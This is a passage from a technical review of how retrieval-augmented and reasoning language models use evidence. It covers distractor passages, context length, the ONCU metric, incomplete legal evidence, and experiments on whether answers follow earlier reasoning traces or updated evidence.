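The error analysis is harder to use. Ying and colleagues say that when concepts are supplied, the remaining errors are mostly procedural. But the model that labeled the errors attributed slightly more of them to missing concepts than to faulty reasoning, an average of 9.2 versus 8.4 per tested model. The method also calls for 50 wrong answers per model, with at least one label each, yet GPT-5.1 has only 13 labels in this condition. The paper's text doesn't give the number of questions in the benchmark or confidence intervals, so the precision of the averages is also unclear. Still, the drop with distractors is unlikely to be just noise, since 12 of the 14 models lost between 9.9 and 19.3 points.

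### ONCU: how much of the available benefit a model recovers

A 10-point gain from retrieved passages is impressive if gold evidence would have added 12 points, but disappointing if it would have added 50. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models under Matched Evidence*, proposes a measure that takes this into account, called oracle-reference normalized context utilization (ONCU). Let $S_{\text{no}}$ be a model's score without evidence, $S_{\text{gold}}$ its score with only the gold evidence, and $S_c$ its score with some other context $c$. Then

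$$\text{ONCU}(c)=\frac{S_c-S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{gold}}-S_{\text{no}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the retrieved passages help the model as much as the gold evidence does, and 0 means that they don't help at all. Suppose two models both have an F1 score of 0.60 with retrieved passages and 0.80 with gold evidence. If the first scores 0.20 without evidence, it gains 0.40 of a possible 0.60 from the passages, or 67%. If the second scores 0.50 without evidence, it gains 0.10 of a possible 0.30, or 33%. The passages therefore contribute much more to the first model's score, although both models score the same with retrieval.

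The ratio is meaningful only if gold evidence improves the score, so Xia sorts the questions into groups, drops the groups where gold evidence doesn't help, and averages the ratio over the rest. Xia also sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1, so the averages don't show when a context lowered the score.

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on 200 synthetic questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each model answered every question four times, for a total of 18,000 answers: with no evidence, with all the passages (gold and distractors), with up to three chunks from a keyword search, and with only the gold evidence. The table shows what percentage of the available benefit each model recovered.

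| Model | Synthetic: all passages | Retrieved | HotpotQA: all passages | Retrieved | 2WikiMultiHopQA: all passages | Retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 | 98.1 | 90.6 | 63.9 | 61.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 99.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 36.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 51.5 | 84.2 | 71.9 | 53.6 | 36.9 | 21.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 76.0 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 56.8 | 37.1 | 25.4 |
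| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 62.5 | 99.6 | 80.9 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 30.8 |

On the two Wikipedia-based sets, every model did better with all the passages than with the search results, probably because the search missed part of the evidence. A rule-based audit of 2WikiMultiHopQA classified 41–44% of the three original models' answers with retrieved chunks as failures to locate evidence, compared with 1–10% of their answers with all the passages. Better searches that returned up to 16 chunks narrowed the gap. For example, they raised Qwen2.5-14B's recovery on HotpotQA from 63.9% to as much as 76.2%, still below its 90.6% with all the passages.

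HotpotQA's percentages leave out the questions that models could answer best from memory. Only 28 to 30 of its 38 groups were valid, and for the three original models, the excluded groups already had average F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.78 without evidence. Many of the ratios are also based on only a few questions, because the 200 questions are split into 38 groups. The plain F1 scores cover all the questions and also show an advantage from having all the passages, so that advantage doesn't depend on how Xia calculates the ratio.

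### A possible fault in the synthetic results

The result is the opposite on the synthetic questions, where models do far better with the search results than with the full text. Xia concludes that models fail to use evidence embedded in a long input. A larger test with 3,200 synthetic questions seems to confirm this, because recovery from the full text fell steeply as the text grew longer.

| Length of text | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B | If a model saw only the last 4,800 tokens |
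| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 99.9% | 98.0% | 79.1% | 100% |
| 8,000 tokens | 59.9% | 61.8% | 54.3% | 60% |
| 16,000 tokens | 30.1% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 30% |
| 32,000 tokens | 16.3% | 15.0% | 15.7% | 10–20% |

The last column, which is not part of Xia's analysis, suggests another explanation. The test put the evidence at ten evenly spaced positions in each text. If a model processed only the last 4,800 tokens or so, that range would include all ten positions in the shortest texts, six when the length doubled and three when it doubled again. In the longest texts, one position would fall clearly within the range and a second would be right on the boundary.

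The results match this pattern closely. At 32,000 tokens, both Qwen models recovered all of the benefit when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text, and 43% and 50% when it was in the tenth before that. They recovered almost nothing from earlier positions. Models can have trouble with evidence far from the end of a prompt, but it would be odd for three models to have the same sharp cutoff. The software may have dropped the beginning of each long prompt, even though Xia set the limit at 32,768 tokens. In that case, the models never received the earlier evidence. The number of tokens each model processed would show whether this happened.

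The Wikipedia-based questions normally come with about ten short passages, so a limit of this kind would probably affect them much less.

### Distractors and length

Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, and either change could lower accuracy. DeR2 does not separate the two effects. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) kept the length nearly constant and varied how closely the distractors resembled the question. Each prompt had one 50-word excerpt with the answer and 19 without it. In one condition, all 19 were the top results of a keyword search. In the other, the researchers replaced 15 of them with excerpts that ranked far lower.

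| Excerpts in the prompt | Phi-2, exact match | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold excerpt alone | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Gold and 19 close distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| Gold, 4 close and 15 remote distractors | 30.5% | 26.5% |

Replacing most of the close distractors recovered 6.0 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen, so resemblance itself matters. The interval for Qwen just includes zero, but other measures showed a clear gain for both models. Most of the loss remained, and it could come from the length of the prompt or from the four close distractors that were left. The models are also very small, and Qwen's exact-match score didn't recover at all with 80-word excerpts.

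Even a few distractors close to the question may cause much of the loss in accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the share of distractors that were close to the question, while always including the passage with the answer and keeping the prompt at a fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy usually fell steeply as this share rose from zero to 10%, then much more slowly. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the first 10% caused 58% of the total loss.

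Gao and colleagues explain this by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens in its context. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. Let $p$ be the share of close distractors and $r$ the number of times more attention a close distractor attracts than an easy one. In a long prompt, the attention left for the gold passage, relative to a prompt with no close distractors, is approximately

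$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)}\approx\frac{1}{1+p(r-1)}$$

With $r$ = 33, making 10% of the distractors close ones reduces attention to the gold passage by 76%. Making all of them close reduces it by 97%, so the remaining 90% add only 21 percentage points. This could explain the limited recovery in the experiment by Repantis and colleagues, where four of the 19 distractors, or 21%, were still close. It also suggests that a filter that removes half of the misleading passages may help very little. But in a 128,000-token prompt of 100–150-token passages, 10% is about 100 passages, far more than most RAG systems retrieve.

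### Reasoning models and irrelevant text

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven reasoning models would ignore irrelevant passages on 11 datasets. They added either a random document, an unrelated chat or a misleading text that a language model had written for the question. These are three of the models' scores on MuSiQue.

| Model | No added text | Random document | Misleading text |
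| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Random documents did some harm to all three, and they harmed DeepSeek-R1 almost as much as the misleading texts did. However, *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark that separates related from random distractors, cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents raised scores.

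The headline result in *Lost in the Noise*, a drop of about 80%, comes from the weakest of the seven models, an 8-billion-parameter one, and depends on how the scores are averaged. Lee and colleagues average the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply when any one score is close to zero. With misleading texts, this model scored 0.8 on one set of tool-use tasks. With an ordinary average, its score falls by about 45%. The misleading texts are also artificial, so they may lower scores more than normal search results would.

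Lee and colleagues also found that when prompts contained distractors, accuracy fell as reasoning traces became longer. This could mean a model builds on the misleading text as it reasons. But harder questions tend to produce longer traces, so the correlation alone doesn't show that more reasoning causes more errors.

*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) varied the share of irrelevant documents more systematically, from 0 to 0.75, but its scores are too low to show much. It tested the reasoning model K2-Think-v2 on three datasets, with between 5 and 100 documents per prompt. It compared long prompts, RAG and a hybrid of the two in 120 configurations, with about 60 answers each. On NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, the average F1 was 0.050 for the hybrid, 0.048 for long prompts and 0.035 for RAG. No answer in any configuration was an exact match.

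The study attributes the lack of exact matches to the model's long, step-by-step replies. Length could also explain the low F1 scores. If a 100-word reply contains a correct two-word answer, its precision is 0.02 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.04. Differences of one or two hundredths could therefore reflect the length of the replies rather than their correctness. On MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations based on several documents, 20–33% of answers contained invented information, with no consistent relationship to the noise ratio. These results do not show that K2-Think-v2 can ignore noise, because testing that requires a model that answers reasonably well without noise and a score that reflects how well it answers.

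### Evidence that leaves something out

A retrieved text can be relevant and accurate but still omit something that changes the answer. Suppose the courier's surcharge for parcels over 5 kilograms is listed on a separate page. A model given only the main price list will calculate $12.50, with no obvious sign that the total is wrong. If the model learned about the surcharge in training, it has to apply that knowledge even though the price list seems complete.

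*Judgement Day* (Murugapandian, 2026) tests this problem on three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with 239 questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Each model answered with no retrieved text and with retrieved legal rules, from which the system deliberately withheld a controlling court decision. The models answered under both conditions in each of three roles, such as a judge who follows the text strictly, for a total of 4,302 answers.

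| Task | Questions | Change in accuracy with incomplete evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearsay | 94 | −21 points (77% to 56%) |
| Types of trademark | 95 | 0 points |
| Jurisdiction over a defendant | 50 | −2 points |

Overall accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. The 87% is higher than any single model's accuracy, so it may come from a vote among the three models. The average of their individual accuracies fell from 84% to 76%. Nearly all of the decline came from the hearsay questions.

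Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. US courts generally exclude it, but Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows exceptions, such as a remark made in sudden excitement. In *Crawford v. Washington*, the Supreme Court limited the use of some of these statements in criminal trials. Murugapandian's explanation is that models recall *Crawford* when they have no retrieved text, but not when they are given Rule 803.

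This explanation doesn't fit the questions. Murugapandian's *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* describes the task as deciding whether evidence is admissible, but the LegalBench labels record only whether it is hearsay. Hazy Research's *hearsay*, which describes the dataset, says the task ignores exceptions to the hearsay rule. An excited remark can be both hearsay and admissible, so *Crawford* cannot change the correct answer to any of these questions. The retrieved rules may instead have led the models to answer whether a court would admit the evidence, which would be a distractor effect rather than the result of a missing decision.

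The design cannot distinguish these explanations because it has only two conditions, as *Reasoning Over Recall* makes clear. A third condition that supplied both the rules and the court decision would help. If accuracy recovered, omitting the decision would be the likely cause, but if it stayed low, the rules would be the problem. The test would also need questions whose correct answers depend on the withheld decision.

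## What the answer draws on when evidence and reasoning are both present

When a model reasons over retrieved passages before answering, its context contains two sources for the answer, the passages and the reasoning trace based on them. If they agree, a correct answer could come from either. If someone then replaces a passage, perhaps because a fact has changed, the trace may still contain the old conclusion.

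*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) studies both situations by splitting question answering into two stages. First, a model reads a question and some evidence and writes a reasoning trace. The same model then writes a short answer from the question, the stored trace and some evidence. In this second stage, the researchers can change or remove the trace and the evidence independently. They used 2,000 questions from each of HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which mix the gold evidence with distractors.

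The second stage takes one of two forms:

- **Continuation.** The prompt contains the question and the evidence. A program inserts the trace into the model's thinking block, the part of its output reserved for reasoning, and closes the block. The model then completes the answer as if it had just finished thinking.
- **Separate call.** The program sends a new request with thinking turned off. The user's message contains an instruction to answer briefly, the question, the trace and finally the evidence.

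Continuation resembles a reasoning model answering right after its own trace, while a separate call resembles a system that passes stored notes to a later step. The model does no further reasoning in either case.

### Removing the trace or the evidence

In the main removal tests, Li and colleagues compared six open models on the two benchmarks. Removing the trace changed more answers than removing all the evidence in eight of the twelve model-benchmark combinations. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, removing the trace changed 44.8% of answers, and removing the evidence changed 24.0%. Three of the four exceptions involve models that often wrote no trace, so there was less to remove. The fourth is Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, where only 49% of the traces contained the correct answer, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B.

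These results could suggest that evidence hardly matters. Qwen3-4B's accuracy (exact match, in percent) shows why that would be a mistake.

| Available when the model answers | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence and trace | 48.0 | 29.6 |
| Evidence only | 41.5 | 18.1 |
| Trace only | 50.7 | 30.3 |
| Neither | 13.3 | 1.8 |

The model did slightly better with the trace alone than with the trace and the evidence together, but it had written that trace with all the passages in its prompt. With no evidence at either stage, it scored 11.2% on HotpotQA and 3.0% on MuSiQue. The evidence therefore adds about 37 points on HotpotQA and 27 on MuSiQue, and most of that gain comes through the trace.

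The table's "trace only" row already includes the effect of retrieval, so the table does not separate retrieval from reasoning as a two-by-two experiment would. The interaction of about −31 points on HotpotQA mostly reflects the overlap in information between the trace and the passages, and doesn't show that retrieval and reasoning interfere with each other.

The share of changed answers is also a poor guide to accuracy. Removing the trace changed 44.8% of Qwen3-4B's HotpotQA answers but lowered its accuracy by only 6.5 points. Many of the changes must have been corrections, swaps of one wrong answer for another, or different wordings of the same answer.

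Another experiment supports the idea that a trace can replace the evidence. *Thinking as Compression* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short traces from long contexts, then had a model answer from the question and the trace alone. On MuSiQue, F1 was 55.2 with traces limited to a quarter of the context's length, compared with 34.7 with the full context and 10.8 with neither. The training used questions from the same benchmarks, which probably explains some of the improvement over the full context.

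### The final line and a summary of the evidence

Li and colleagues replaced the traces of two Qwen3 models with different texts to find out which parts of a trace matter. The prompt still contained all the evidence, including distractors. The table shows exact match in percent.

| Text in place of the trace | HotpotQA: Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue: Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
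| The model's own trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Its final line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except its final line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| Summary of gold evidence | 47.5 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| Trace from another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Placeholder instead of a trace | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |

The final line alone stayed within 2 points of the full trace, but the earlier lines can also help. For Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA, the final line alone adds 8.5 points over the score with a placeholder and the earlier lines alone add 6.5, but the full trace adds only 9.4. The two parts can largely replace each other, probably because the earlier lines often contain the answer too. For Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark, the earlier lines add almost nothing.

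The summary consists of sentences from the gold evidence, cut to the length of the model's own trace. It contains no reasoning, yet it came within 1.5 points of the trace on HotpotQA and beat it by more than 2 points on MuSiQue. On these questions, a trace may help mainly by picking out the relevant facts from a crowded prompt. But the summary had an unfair advantage because the researchers selected its sentences using the benchmark's annotations. For MuSiQue, they chose the sentences that contain the answer to each step.

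Both models scored far lower with a trace from another question than with a placeholder, even though the prompt still contained all the evidence. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B did worse than it had with neither evidence nor a trace. Under continuation, which these tests used, the models evidently rely on a trace even when it is unrelated to the question.

Models also copy specific errors from reasoning traces. Li and colleagues took questions that four Qwen3 models had answered correctly and replaced the correct answer in each trace with the title of a distractor passage. Between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model and benchmark, and in 28–42% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting the line most similar to the gold evidence made only 5–16% of the answers wrong.

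### Evidence before and after the trace

Since the conclusion in the trace influences the answer so much, good evidence should help most before the model writes that conclusion. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the distractors from one stage or both. These are the MuSiQue scores for three models.

| Evidence for the trace | Evidence for the answer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
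| Full context | Full context | 29.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Full context | Gold only | 33.2 | 39.5 | 37.2 |
| Gold only | Full context | 41.3 | Not reported | 47.5 |
| Gold only | Gold only | 44.6 | 47.0 | 48.3 |

For Qwen3-8B, removing the distractors at the answer stage added 4.5 points, and removing them before the reasoning trace as well added another 7.5. The other two models were tested with all four combinations of context at the two stages, so the order of comparison can't distort their results. Gold evidence before the trace added nearly 12 points for both models, while gold evidence at the answer stage added only 3.6 points for one and 1.3 for the other. The interactions were less than 1 point, so the two gains are nearly additive.

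A length limit slightly exaggerates the gains on MuSiQue. Li and colleagues cut each full context at 12,000 characters, which removed at least one gold passage for 8.6% of the questions. Excluding those questions, Qwen3-8B's three scores are 36.6, 41.1 and 47.8, so the pattern is the same.

A trace based on bad evidence can be worse than no trace. When Qwen3-4B wrote its HotpotQA traces from distractors alone and then received the gold evidence, it scored 17.0%. It scored 41.5% when it had the full context, including all the distractors, and no trace.

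How much late evidence helps also depends on whether the model answers by continuation or in a separate call. With only distractors throughout, gpt-oss-20b failed 1,578 HotpotQA questions in both settings. Adding gold evidence beside the old trace corrected 4.1% of these failures under continuation and 32.4% under a separate call. Having the model write a new trace from the gold evidence corrected about 50% in both settings.

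### Conflicts between a trace and current evidence

Testing directly what the model follows requires a trace and evidence that support different answers. Li and colleagues created such conflicts by replacing the correct answer throughout the gold passages with a false one of the same type. In one example, the edited passage gave a false birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon. Google's Gemma4-E4B wrote a trace from this passage and concluded that Fallon was born there. The researchers then restored the original passage and asked for an answer. The model repeated the false birthplace under continuation but gave the true one in a separate call with the same trace and passage.

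They ran this test in both directions, pairing each version of the evidence with the trace from the other version. They kept only the cases where each trace clearly stated the answer from its own evidence. On the same cases, they also removed traces that agreed with the evidence to measure how much those traces contribute to accuracy. The table shows the results with gold evidence and no distractors.

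| Model and benchmark | Trace's contribution, continuation | Trace's contribution, separate call | Followed current evidence, continuation | Followed current evidence, separate call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
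| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, the trace contributes 4.7 points whether the model answers in the same call or a separate one, but in a separate call the model follows the current evidence more than three times as often. A removal test alone would have missed this difference because it measures how much a model gains from a trace, which gives little indication of whether the model will abandon the trace when the evidence changes.

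The 4.7-point gain may be close to the maximum, because gpt-oss-20b already answered about 92% of these HotpotQA questions correctly without a trace, which left room for a gain of only about 8 points. Adding distractors lowers the starting score and leaves more room for improvement. The trace then adds 14.7 points under continuation and 11.1 in a separate call. This difference is still small, whereas the model follows the evidence in 15.3% of conflicts under continuation and 71.0% in a separate call.

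The results also show that an answer can be faithful to a model's reasoning and still contradict the passage in its prompt. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace and agrees with the trace's conclusion. A model that repeats the false birthplace from its trace does well on both tests.

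A model can also follow the evidence and still be wrong. In half of the conflicts, the current evidence is the edited version, so the passage is false and the trace is correct. When gpt-oss-20b answered in a separate call, it gave the false answer in 72% of these HotpotQA cases. It followed the evidence more often (84%) when the evidence was true, perhaps because it had also memorized some of the true answers. Answering in a separate call therefore makes a system easier to correct, but also easier to mislead with a false passage.

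### Input order and the model's own words

The two forms of the second stage differ in the instruction, where the trace appears and what comes last. To test the effect of order, Li and colleagues moved the evidence before the trace in the separate call, so that the trace came last, as it does under continuation. On HotpotQA, the share of conflicts in which Gemma4-E4B followed the evidence fell from 74.2% to 37.8%. Across both benchmarks, this reordering accounted for 60–91% of the gap between the two forms for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B.

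It accounted for much less with gpt-oss-20b, about 13% of the gap on HotpotQA and 40% on MuSiQue. The rest must come from the thinking block or the instruction, but the experiment changed both at once.

Models might trust a trace more because they treat it as their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar effect in 14 non-reasoning models by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. On average, the models corrected the error 64.5% less often when it was in their own reply, so a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct about 28% of its own. However, when Li and colleagues labeled the trace in a separate call as the model's own earlier reasoning, the models followed the evidence 3 to 8 points more often. If ownership matters, the effect probably comes from where the text appears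 in the conversation rather than from who is named as its author.

Order also matters when nothing in the prompt conflicts. In *Trace as State*, Zou and Tang (2026) had three large models work through very long texts, then try again with their own traces from the first attempt. The traces were placed either before or after the text, and placing them before it worked better in 26 of 27 comparisons. In one task, a model has to find every node that links to a given node in a long list of connections. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview solved 29.2% of these problems on its first attempt, 43.0% with the traces after the list and 81.8% with the traces before it.

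Zou and Tang's explanation is that a language model processes text in order, so a trace can only influence how the model reads the text after it. They illustrate the advantage with a simplified memory problem in which something starts in one of $m$ possible states and a text describes how the state changes. A reader who knows the starting state tracks only one state, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits of memory. A reader who learns the starting state only at the end may have to remember the outcome for every possible start, which takes $m\log_2 m$ bits. With four states, that is 2 bits against 8. The calculation only suggests why order might matter, because it describes the worst case for a reader who cannot look back, and a language model can still attend to earlier text.

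The conflict results fit this explanation, because the separate call puts the trace before the evidence. They also fit a simple tendency to rely on whatever comes last, and the experiment by Li and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Distractors

A separate call works less well when the current evidence includes distractors. On MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 62.1% of conflicts without distractors and 41.3% with them. Qwen3-14B's share fell from 40.7% to 25.3%, and Gemma4-E4B's from 59.5% to 52.7%. On HotpotQA, only Qwen3-14B was much affected, with its share falling from 60.1% to 45.5%. The conclusion of an old trace takes up only a line or two, while the model has to find the new answer among up to twenty passages, which probably explains why it often follows the trace.

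### Reasoning again

A system can also respond to changed evidence by having the model check the trace or reason again. Li and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA conflicts. Under continuation, telling the model to check each step against the evidence did not help. It followed the evidence in 12.9% of conflicts with this instruction and 14.1% without it. When the model reasoned again, with the old trace included as notes that might be outdated, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts, compared with 60.1% in a separate call without new reasoning.

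The checking instruction had little chance to work, because the program had already closed the thinking block and the model had to answer at once. A fairer test would let the model check before answering. The success of new reasoning is also hard to attribute to reasoning alone, since the prompt included a warning about the notes and put the notes before the evidence.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) isolates the effect of new reasoning more clearly. In its task, a model moves files but must not touch locked ones. A background program sometimes announces that it has switched a file's lock without giving the new setting, so the model has to work out the setting from the history. The researchers chose moments when the model had correctly noted whether a file was locked, then switched the lock. They measured the response on a scale where 0 means no net change in behavior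 and 1 means the model always adjusts correctly. With the same notes in the prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without new reasoning and 0.33 with it.

The old notes could do harm. When a file had just become locked and Qwen3-8B did not reason again, it moved the file anyway in 31 of 75 cases with its notes, compared with 10 of 75 without them. With both the notes and new reasoning, it still made this mistake in 21 cases.

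Where the new reasoning takes place can also matter. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. After a model had reasoned about one image, they swapped it for a similar image with a different answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw the second image from the start, but only 34.1% when it continued after the swap from a sentence about checking the image again. Its accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a new user message asked it to look again. The model could continue reasoning in both conditions after the swap.

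*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a problem is corrected while a model is still reasoning about mathematics or code. When the correction was inserted into the reasoning trace, models often treated it as doubtful and continued with the old problem. Adding a short statement after the correction, written as if by the model, that it came from the user worked slightly better than putting the correction in a new user message. Some models had trouble with the required format after a new message, which may explain part of the difference.

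### Longer traces, other tasks and larger models

The traces in the study by Li and colleagues are very short, averaging 68 tokens in Qwen3-14B's HotpotQA conflicts. Answers in the conflict tests are typically four or five tokens long. The final line of such a short trace can easily contain all the information needed for the answer.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave models gradually longer portions of another model's trace and recorded when they first answered correctly. When the models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of first successes came only once the correct answer had appeared in the trace. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before it appeared, so the earlier steps matter much more if the model can build on them. On MMLU-Pro, which uses multiple-choice questions, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared even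 when the models had to answer immediately, partly because they could answer many questions from their own knowledge.

Zou and Tang's results support the same conclusion. On finding linked nodes, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's score rose from 29.2% to 45.4% when it was given only the answers from its first attempts, and to 81.8% when it was given the full traces. Traces from other problems lowered its score to 14.2%.

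Bad evidence can also affect a trace well before its final line. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) studied 40 traces in which a misleading sentence in the prompt had led a 14-billion-parameter model to a wrong answer, but the trace never mentioned the sentence. They removed the sentence, kept only the beginning of the trace and had the model answer again. When the sentence was a false medical claim, the first third or so of a typical trace was enough to produce the wrong answer half the time. When the sentence simply asserted the answer, almost three quarters of the trace was needed. The sample is small and includes only cases where the misleading sentence had a clear effect.

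It is uncertain how far the conflict results apply to stronger models. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were only somewhat better at abandoning an old trace under continuation. On the HotpotQA conflicts shared by all four sizes, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the evidence 8.7% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 21.4%. In a separate call, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the evidence in 58.4% of 149 conflicts, no better than the small models. Li and colleagues did not test it under continuation, and many commercial services do not let researchers insert a trace into a model's thinking.
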